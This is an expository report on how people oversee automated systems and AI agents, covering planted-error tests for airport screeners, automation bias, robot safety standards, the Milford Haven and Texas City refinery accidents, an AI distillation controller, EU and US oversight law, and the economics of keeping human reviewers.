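Both groups experienced the same staged failures, so the large difference between them came from the feedback. The failures alone changed little. Both groups also reported similar dips in mood when the arm jerked, which suggests that people without feedback noticed the problem but carried on. If so, the lights worked mainly by making people see that the jerking mattered.

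Trust fell after failures in the group with feedback but stayed high in the group without it. A firm that judged the lights by a trust survey would have concluded that they were harmful.

The experimenters knew about each failure in advance, which gave the lights an advantage they couldn't count on in a factory. A real system can warn only of faults its sensors recognise. During any other fault the lights would stay green, as the "OK" light in the flight simulation stayed on when the software missed a fault. The experiment also doesn't show how often people would stop work because of false warnings.

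Legler and Bullinger suggest staging safe failures in real workplaces to keep workers alert, and giving feedback so that workers notice the failures. In the experiment, each failure lengthened a work cycle from about 58 seconds to 68. Nobody worked with the robot long enough to show whether people would get used to staged failures and ignore them.

### Planted errors in live work

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for if it rarely appears. Real bombs and guns are very rare in hand luggage, so many airports use software that inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag. It does this for 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it.

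*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on students searching for a letter among similar shapes. The researchers mixed 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a target. With the planted targets, students found more of the ordinary ones. In a later version with two possible target letters, the share found rose from 68 to 76 per cent. False alarms stayed rare and did not increase, so students weren't just saying "yes" more often.

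However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students didn't inspect more shapes but looked first at those resembling the letter that appeared most often in the planted trials, which may explain the result. An operator who gets planted cracks may therefore become better at finding cracks but no better at noticing a missing bolt hole.

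Buser and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 working screeners and almost 1.2 million planted images. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the images measure a skill that matters. But the records have no comparison group of screeners who never saw planted images, so they can't show that the images improve that skill.

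A firm needs a lot of planted errors to judge one person. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual. They found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

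new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is how many times longer the test becomes. To get from 0.7 to 0.8, k must be about 1.7, so each screener needs roughly 170 images. At this airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, that takes about 5,900 bags.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the planted images as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of these images, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. The link with the covert tests makes this less worrying because those tests used real objects.

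Planted images of this kind measure misses but not needless rejections. To measure those, a firm would also have to plant items it knows are good. Planting test items creates more work too, because screeners have to examine each affected bag again without the fake weapon, and a factory would have to retrieve every planted faulty item its operator missed before the item reached a customer.

### Explanations and confidence scores

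People might be better at telling when a machine is wrong if they know how it reaches its answers. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested two kinds of explanation with students steering a simulated ship away from collisions. An automated aid advised the students to turn left, turn right or stay on course, and they could ignore its advice.

In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took into account safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. Those rules generally favour turning right, to pass behind the other ship. The aid gave the wrong direction on four of 32 turns. Students followed 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48 per cent in an earlier study, whose aid did not take the rules into account. Students followed 68 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with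 85 per cent in the earlier study.

The evidence for this apparently ideal result is weak. The aid had changed along with the explanation, and the comparison was with different students in a different study. The paper's introduction also gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63 per cent, possibly because it covers different trials, and there was no improvement on that figure. The paper reports safer steering in one place and no change in safety in another. Even with the explanation, students followed 72 per cent of the correct turns and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them.

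The second experiment was a fairer test. All 56 students got the explanation, and half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

| | With confidence score | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Trust (1–10) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The scores didn't help students catch errors, lead them to reject more correct advice, or increase their trust in the aid. One reason may be that the scores understated how much the aid's accuracy varied between problems. On the hardest problems, the aid displayed 65 to 69 per cent confidence but was right only 59 per cent of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75 to 80 per cent and was always right.

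This experiment shows that a firm can't assume a confidence score will help. Explanations may still be useful, though, and Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which transparency generally improved the accuracy of people working with automation.

Explanations also take attention to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators do several simulated cockpit tasks at once. The aviators had a higher workload and were worse at monitoring the aircraft's systems when displays showed what the automation was doing and why. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving such information off by default and providing it when pilots ask for it or in particular phases of flight. They measured workload, awareness and trust, so their results don't show whether the displays help pilots catch the automation's mistakes.

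### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see a machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. If they have to record their own answer first, a disagreement becomes visible and gives them a reason to check.

In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard published the best-known test, which gave 199 people an AI's suggestions in several ways. One version required them to decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a firm that asks users which design they prefer could choose a less effective one.

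The 2025 dermatology study, which used a more recent AI system, also had doctors answer before seeing the system's advice. They seldom corrected their own errors when the system was right, possibly because committing to an answer had made them stubborn. But every doctor answered first, so the study can't separate this effect from ordinary distrust of the advice. A better test would randomly assign doctors to see the system's rating before or after giving their own.

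Judging first also means doing much of the work the machine was supposed to save. An operator could hardly do this for 360 castings an hour, but could do it for the few with a marked crack. A programmer supervising a coding agent can't write all the code first, but could write down what a few awkward inputs should produce before opening the agent's work. This suggestion is untested, but it might have exposed the defect in the coding experiment that caused refunds to be ignored.

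### Automation that adjusts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over more of a task when the operator is overloaded and hands some back when the load falls. It could help people catch errors by leaving them time to check, and by giving them enough to do that they don't lose track of the process.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. The effects below are differences between averages, in standard deviations.

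| | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduced workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |

An effect of 0.30 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 58 per cent of the time. The safety category also mixes people's responses to failures with measures of situation awareness, so the 0.30 effect doesn't measure a rise in the share of errors caught. Johnson gives no separate figure for how often people rejected correct output.

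The quality of the 35 studies is unknown. Johnson doesn't identify them, and although the methods section describes checks on how far they disagreed and how prone they were to bias, the paper doesn't report the results. The three confidence intervals also have exactly the same width, which is surprising for outcomes that different studies measured in different ways. The meta-analysis is a reason to test adaptive automation in a particular plant, but its figures are too uncertain to use in a business case.

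According to Johnson, systems that took over tasks when operators showed signs of overload did best, and those that took over when an operator's performance dropped did worst. An operator who could have recovered from a small slip may resent losing control because of it. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, pilots understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when they chose whether to hand over a task than when the system took it over.

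A system that responds to overload also has to detect it. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction* examined 75 recent studies of software that estimates workload and found that about 28 per cent relied on ratings people gave afterwards. Software trained on such ratings predicts how hard people remember the work being, which may differ from how overloaded they were when an error appeared.

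### Shorter shifts, rotation and practice

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or switch to another task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer limit over four months at an international airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to the usual 20 minutes or to sessions of up to 60 minutes, and analysed data from the 41 who completed at least eight sessions.

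In the group with longer sessions, screeners found a steady share of planted weapons throughout when bags arrived at a slow or average rate. When bags arrived fast, the screeners sped up and missed more as the session went on. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study of airport records that gives an idea of the size of this effect. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94 per cent of planted weapons at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30.

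This suggests that firms should limit how fast people check as well as how long. Buser and colleagues think regulators should consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes, which would make staffing easier. But their screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and sessions in the longer group averaged only 35 minutes. The results for the end of the hour therefore come mainly from people who felt able to continue, and screeners might do worse if they had to work the full hour.

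Screeners also sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on. The data don't show how many of those searches were needless, so it's unclear whether screeners were getting better at recognizing harmless bags or just becoming less cautious.

Breaks may improve people's wellbeing even where they don't affect detection. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* found no difference in performance between screeners who took breaks and those who didn't. In another experiment that Buser and colleagues describe, professional screeners who worked for an hour without a break reported more distress than those who rested every 20 minutes.

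Some laboratory evidence supports manual practice. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave people ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a long session with an automated flight simulation. Afterwards, they caught more of the automation's failures than people who had left it running throughout. This supports using short spells of manual work to restore attention, but it is little evidence of how manual work affects skills that fade over months. None of the studies in Johnson's meta-analysis measured long-term skill. Two tested people without the automation afterwards, and one of those found a slight decline among people who had used adaptive automation.

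### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose many of the same remedies for people who supervise AI agents. Firms would plant known errors in an agent's output, and reviewers who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. Reviewers would also record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation and regularly do the work unaided. They drew these ideas from research on other kinds of work and did not test them on agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to appraise staff.

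Another proposal is to make operators periodically review a sample of the security alerts that software has handled, so that they stay in practice and don't come to trust it blindly. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) describe such software for submarines in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. It would handle more of the low-value alerts by itself when the crew is busy, and would keep a record of every alert it handled. It would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such data can predict poor reviewing.

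Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions would catch few errors directly. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, ten of them wrong, and a person reviews 50 chosen at random. There is about a 40 per cent chance that the sample contains at least one error, and the reviewer might still miss it. Forced review would therefore be worthwhile only if it kept people attentive or showed how often the agent fails.

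A firm would learn more about the reviewer from planted errors, because it knows where they are, but they would accumulate slowly. If a programmer reviews 20 pieces of an agent's code a day and 3 per cent of them contain a planted error, it would take about 167 working days for the programmer to see 100 planted errors. By then, the firm may well have replaced the agent with one that makes different mistakes.

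## Oversight of robots and plants: safety functions and legal duties

Airport screeners regularly practice on planted weapons and work short sessions, yet they still miss some. Engineers who design robot cells and chemical plants expect operators to miss things too, so they build in safety functions. These are responses, such as a protective stop, that bring a machine to a safe state whether or not anyone has noticed the danger.

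### Stopping a robot in time

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, and the robot stays still until someone resets it. A sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when somebody steps through a light beam, and some robots resume by themselves once the area is clear.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers both kinds of stop. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the finished installation, according to The Robot Report. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes in the 2025 revision. Part 1 now includes requirements for robots in collaborative applications, sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and gives a test for the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. It also covers cybersecurity, since an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit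 can defeat its protection. Part 2 lists many more safety functions than before, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

A cobot can work without a fence if it can't hit anyone hard enough to injure them. ISO's 2016 guidance on collaborative robots set force limits for each part of the body, such as 65 newtons for steady contact with the face and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, for the hand. These limits offer little protection if the robot is holding a blade, so the installer has to assess the tool and the workpiece as well as the arm.

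Faster and heavier robots need separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and stop the robot before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is a sum:

separation distance = person's travel + robot's travel before it reacts + robot's stopping distance + allowance for reach + allowance for measurement error

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. Its sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3 seconds.

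| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 m/s for 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | Average of 0.5 m/s for 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Reach, such as a hand the sensor hasn't yet detected | Fixed allowance | 0.20 m |
| Measurement error | Fixed allowance | 0.10 m |

0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 m

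Over half the distance comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot helps mainly because the person has less time to walk before the arm stops. At half the speed, with equally hard braking, the arm stops 0.25 seconds after the person crosses the line, and the distance falls to 0.79 metres. A robot can therefore slow down as people approach and stop only if they come closer.

The same calculation shows why a supervisor with a stop button can't replace the sensor. If the supervisor needs one second to see the danger and press the button, the person walks another 1.6 metres and the arm moves another metre, so the safe distance grows to 3.79 metres. It would be greater still if the supervisor were looking at the wrong screen.

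### Robots that learn or fall over

An engineer can step through a conventional robot program and check every path the arm will take, but a learned policy, such as a neural network that turns camera images into movements, has no list of paths to check. The separation distance depends on the robot's top speed, reaction time and braking, not on knowing its path. A distance of 1.19 metres is therefore as safe for a learned policy as for a fixed program if a separate safety controller enforces the speed limit and can stop the arm whatever the policy commands.

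The engineer must assume that the arm may move in any direction its limits allow, so the protected area may need to be larger. A robot trained to pick up unfamiliar objects may also pick up something sharp. The hardest case is a safety function that is itself learned, such as a camera system trained to recognise people. If it fails to recognise someone who is crouching, the robot doesn't stop. The robot in Goseong apparently mistook a man for a box. A simpler sensor that reacts to anything in an area that should be empty doesn't have to distinguish people from boxes.

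When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid robot that balances on legs may fall over. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit someone 1.7 metres away, well beyond the distance in the example. It could kneel before switching off, but kneeling takes time and requires working motors and balance software, either of which may be what failed.

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that balance actively. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, from the British manufacturing trade association MTA, makes the case for writing one. The existing standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. Factories were already using these machines.

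ISO lists the new standard, 25785-1, as a committee draft, so experts are still commenting on it. It will cover robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces closed to the public, and it leaves out robots that a person steers continuously. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, will follow. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard may not appear until 2028. Until then, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, firms that use humanoids bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. The simplest precaution is to keep people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them.

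### Layers of protection in a process plant

A robot arm can usually stop within a second, but a chemical plant can't, because hot liquid stays hot and pressure may go on rising after the pumps stop. Plant engineers therefore use several layers of protection. Ordinary controls keep the process within its limits, alarms alert the operator if those controls fail, and an automatic shutdown system acts if the operator doesn't. Relief valves, flares and distance from occupied buildings limit the damage if all of these fail.

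The value of each layer depends on its independence from the others. Suppose the level control on a tower fails once in ten years, operators deal with the resulting alarm nine times out of ten, and a separate shutdown system works 99 times out of 100. The expected rate of overfilling is

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years. Without the shutdown system, it would be once in 100 years. But if the controller, the alarm and the shutdown system all use the same level sensor, one broken sensor disables all three, and the multiplication is wrong. Engineers avoid this by giving the shutdown system its own sensors, computer and valves.

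Unnecessary shutdowns can also be dangerous, because the plant must then be restarted. The oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running. Operators commonly install three sensors and shut the plant down only when at least two detect a hazard, so that a single faulty sensor can neither trigger a shutdown nor prevent one.

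### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded after a disturbance lasting several hours. Liquid was flowing into a distillation tower but not out of it. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the control system showed an outlet valve as open when it was shut. The displays gave operators no overview of the process, and they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

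They also had far too many alarms. In roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 of them, or about 25 a minute. Nobody can read, understand and act on a new alarm every two or three seconds, so an important alarm was of little use among hundreds of unimportant ones.

Industry guidance now treats about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator in normal operation, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. At Milford Haven the rate was about 25 times the flood threshold. To meet the guidance, a plant's engineers have to decide which alarms require an operator to act, and suppress those that merely signal the consequences of a fault already on the screen. HSE also recommended an automatic device that would act however many alarms were sounding, such as one that shuts off the feed to an overfull tower.

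### A false reading at Texas City

Eleven years later, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled another tower while restarting a unit. The explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, compares the level on the operator's screen with the true level.

| Time | Reading | Height the reading implied | True height of liquid |
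|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The tower was 52 metres tall, but the instrument could measure the liquid level only in a short span near the bottom. It sensed how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged weight, so once liquid covered the weight completely, adding more did not change the reading. Before the explosion at 13:20, the furnace heated the liquid and made it less dense. The liquid then pushed up less on the weight, and the reading fell while the tower filled.

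The operator on duty saw the level reading fall and believed it, because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. A second, independent alarm should have sounded when the liquid reached 2.4 metres, but it didn't, which made the reading more believable. The glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there wasn't time before the startup.

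The operator could also have detected the problem by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. Feed had been entering for about three hours before any heavy product left. But his screen showed the flow out of the unit without the flow in, and the startup procedure included no instruction to compare them and no method for doing so. More vigilance might have helped him, but only if it had led him to doubt an instrument whose reading matched his expectations.

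One alarm did work, sounding at 3:09 in the morning, but the night shift went on filling the tower. In the 19 startups since April 2000, the level had passed that alarm's setting 65 times. Operators often overfilled the tower on purpose because a low level could damage the furnace. The CSB found that they were following established work practices that managers had failed to correct, and it didn't regard the crew as incompetent. Some people in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for more than a month without a day off.

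The tower had no system to shut it down automatically when the level was too high, so preventing an overflow depended on the operators. The CSB cites an industry ranking of safeguards that puts procedures last, below active devices such as emergency shutdown systems and passive measures such as keeping less hazardous material on site. The CSB recommended independent shutdown systems for towers where overfilling could be severe, and recognised that the instruments in these systems would need maintenance. Nine months later, operators overfilled a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, after a newly installed level instrument failed.

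Keeping trailers away from the unit would have protected people whatever the instruments showed. All 15 people who died in the 2005 explosion were in or near contractors' trailers, one of which stood 121 feet (37 metres) from the unit. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes a later industry standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas.

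### An AI controller at a distillation tower

ENEOS Materials has let AI control part of a distillation process at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years. The process purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in one tower steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company handed this work to the AI. Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored the article.

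Engineers first trained the AI by trial and error in a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. In January 2022, the AI began setting the valves directly and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the following year, the tower used about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control.

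Operators can switch the AI off and return to the conventional control system. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe actions or trigger a shutdown, stay active whether the AI or a person is in control. Safety limits therefore take priority over the operator, and the operator over the software, much as on the construction robot that drills concrete.

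The operators also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have adjusted the valves about 3,400 times in those 35 days. Control Global gives no figures on how often operators have switched the AI off or how well they then ran the tower. The results are good evidence that AI can run this tower reliably, but little evidence of how well operators can take over from it.

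Yokogawa (2025) announced that the same technology was now in use at a larger plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Its safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Yokogawa gives no details of how operators can override the agents.

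### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that overseers can not only understand, override and stop it but also stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
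- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs it generates for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed these duties and changed which industrial systems they will cover. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates, and the table shows what they mean for industry.

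| System | Main rules | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that assigns work according to workers' behaviour, or monitors their performance | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of a lift or pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent assessment | The same | 2 August 2028 |
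| Robot or other machine with a learned safety function | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |

Robots were in the same group as lifts until the amendment. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery because applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might lead to overlaps. As a result, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* calls this a sector-specific approach. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt a further act clarifying how the rules fit together.

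The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to Orrick, AI used solely to optimise performance doesn't count, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. If the Yokkaichi tower had been part of a European gas supply, its owner might have argued that the AI only saved steam and that the interlocks would contain any failure. That argument would be much weaker if the AI and the interlocks shared a sensor, so firms also have a legal reason to keep them separate.

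The duties that begin on 2 December 2027 do not apply to systems already on the market before that date unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A power company that installs a system in 2026 and makes no substantial changes to it could therefore run it for years without having to meet those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they have not been modified.

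The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be designed for human oversight. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. If a safety function relies on machine learning that changes its own behaviour, an independent body must assess it before sale. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous factory vehicle remotely, and the vehicle must alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention. The vehicle must not run when this supervisory function is off.

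Harmonised standards, which give manufacturers an agreed way to show compliance, may not be ready in time. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until then and to consider the state of science and technology, though these will offer little guidance for humanoid robots.

### What the United States requires

The United States has no federal equivalent of Articles 14 and 26. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces rules on hazards and protections such as machine guards. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, so much of the detailed guidance on robot safety comes from industry standards. The Robot Report describes US and Canadian preparations to adopt the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 as national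 standards.

OSHA has a detailed rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. It requires firms to analyse hazards, set safe limits, write procedures and train operators. Firms must also review the safety of changes in technology or equipment before making them, and a new AI controller would normally count as such a change. But according to the CSB, the rule doesn't require a review for changes in staffing, budgets or organisation. A firm might therefore have to review the AI that takes over a tower but not the firm's later decision to halve the control-room crew. After Texas City, the CSB recommended that OSHA close this gap, and in March 2025 it still classed OSHA's response as unacceptable.

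### Can anyone meet a duty to stay aware of automation bias?

The AI Act's requirement is easy to meet if it is read narrowly. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on the screen and in the manual, and a deployer could explain it in training. Operators would then know about the problem, but they might still defer to the system. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

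A stricter reading would require operators to notice when they are relying on the machine too much, which nobody can guarantee. Pilots in one experiment remembered checking cues that had never been there, and programmers who missed an agent's defects were usually confident in the code. An inspector who asked such people whether they were aware of their bias might learn nothing useful, even if they answered sincerely.

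The requirement makes more sense as a duty on the firm to find out whether its overseers can catch errors, and to change the work if they can't. The firm could test them with planted errors, but the Act sets no pass mark, and a small test is imprecise. An operator who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70 per cent, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. Pooling results for a whole control room would give a more useful figure and put less pressure on individuals.

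Supporters of legal duties can point out that operators at Texas City lacked things they couldn't supply by trying harder, including rest, a screen that showed both flows, and managers who acted on earlier warnings. A duty to provide competence, authority and support lets inspectors demand them before an accident, and a worker who stops a production line can cite the duty if a manager objects.

Texas City also shows that such duties can exist only on paper. OSHA's rule already required safe upper and lower limits for the process, but BP had set no upper limit for the level in the tower. Managers had certified the startup procedure as up to date every year. An oversight duty could likewise be met on paper, with a named overseer and a training certificate, even if nobody can tell when the machine is wrong.

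Critics also fear that a named overseer will become the person to blame. The AI Act weakens this objection legally because it places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer, but an employer may still discipline that person. Firms may also treat human oversight as a substitute for engineering, although awareness will not protect a person who is 1.19 metres from a moving arm and has 0.4 seconds to react.

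On balance, the oversight duties are worth having where people have minutes to act and independent evidence to consult, as in a control room with a second, working level gauge. In such places, inspectors should focus on whether that gauge works, how many planted errors the crew caught last month, and what happened to the last person who pressed the stop button unnecessarily. They should spend less time on whether operators have heard of automation bias.

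## When it pays a firm to keep a person in control

Where the law doesn't require a human overseer, a firm can decide for itself whether to pay for one. Reviewing an item of a machine's output pays if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose an AI agent prepares hazard labels for a chemical supplier and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors, each uncaught error costs the firm $1,000, and each review costs $4. Reviewing a label saves an average of 2% × 50% × $1,000 = $10, which is more than the review costs, so the firm keeps the reviewer.

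A better agent then cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent. Review now saves the firm only $2.50 a label, less than its $4 cost, so the firm stops paying for it, although the reviewer is as good as before. But if each error also costs hauliers and other outsiders $1,500, the total benefit of review, to the firm and outsiders together, is 0.5% × 50% × $2,500 = $6.25 a label. That is more than review costs, but the firm would still lose $1.50 a label by paying for it.

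The calculation leaves out the cost of redoing correct labels that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the reviewer rejected 1 per cent of correct labels and each cost $100 to redo, this would add about $1 to the average cost of a review.

The firm could also review only the doubtful labels, if it can identify them. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated how much of an AI tool's output people would have to review to keep errors within a set limit. They would have to review 100 per cent if the tool gave no sign of its confidence, and 49 per cent if it had to cite sources and state its confidence. A version that also checked its own work reduced this to 44 per cent, but it took 2.3 times as long and was the only one to exceed the error limit.

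Reviewing 49 per cent of the labels would cost an average of $1.96 a label. The firm could then afford to keep the reviewer even at the lower error rate, as long as at least 78 per cent of the errors were in the labels it chose to review.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the firm count outsiders' losses as its own. If the firm had to pay for all of them, review would be worth the full $6.25 to it. It would keep the reviewer as long as it expected to pay at least 40 per cent of those losses, since at that share review is worth its $4 cost: 0.5% × 50% × ($1,000 + $600) = $4. It might expect to pay less if victims can't trace the damage to a label or can't afford to sue.

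Liability works badly when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose the $1,500 is an average, where one error in 1,000 causes a fire that costs outsiders $1.5 million and the rest cost them nothing. A firm with assets of $300,000 can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay outsiders only $300 per error. Review is then worth $3.25 a label to the firm, so it drops the reviewer.

Compulsory insurance can close this gap only if the premium depends on how well the firm checks. An insurer that covered every loss could cut the premium by up to $6.25 for each label the firm reviewed, which is more than the review costs. If the premium is the same whether or not the firm checks, insurance removes the firm's remaining reason to check.

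Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies that sell AI agents to compete increasingly on their promise to pay when an agent fails. They also argue that insurance doesn't remove each firm's incentive to leave some of the work of checking agents to others, because firms can use the tools and safety knowledge that other firms' checks produce. They derive these predictions from an economic model and haven't tested them against data.

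### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

So far we have assumed that the reviewer always catches half of the errors, but the catch rate depends on how hard the reviewer looks. Earlier sections described how attention drifts and how people defer to a machine's answer, but even a reviewer capable of perfect attention may decide that looking hard isn't worth the effort.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who hasn't studied a proposal does best to approve it if the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same thing, because an alternative chosen blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could still overrule them. A boss with too many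 decisions to make loses real authority in the same way, and so does an operator with too many machines to supervise.

If a reviewer takes the boss's place and a machine the subordinate's, the model shows what the reviewer gains by studying a case:

gain = B × (1 − eα)

B is the value of the best decision, e is the chance that the machine has a useful recommendation, and α is the average share of B that following the recommendation would bring. Suppose B is $100 and studying the case takes effort worth $10. If eα is 0.75, studying the case gains $25, which is worth the effort. If a better machine raises eα to 0.95, studying gains only $5, so the reviewer approves the recommendation without studying the case.

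Approving the better machine's recommendations unread is sensible here, because that machine alone delivers $95, while the worse machine and a diligent reviewer deliver $90 after subtracting $10 for the reviewer's effort. The firm has a problem when the reviewer bears the whole cost of the effort but only part of the loss from a bad decision. A reviewer who bears a fifth of the loss would gain only $5 from spending $10 of effort on the worse machine's recommendations, and so wouldn't study those either.

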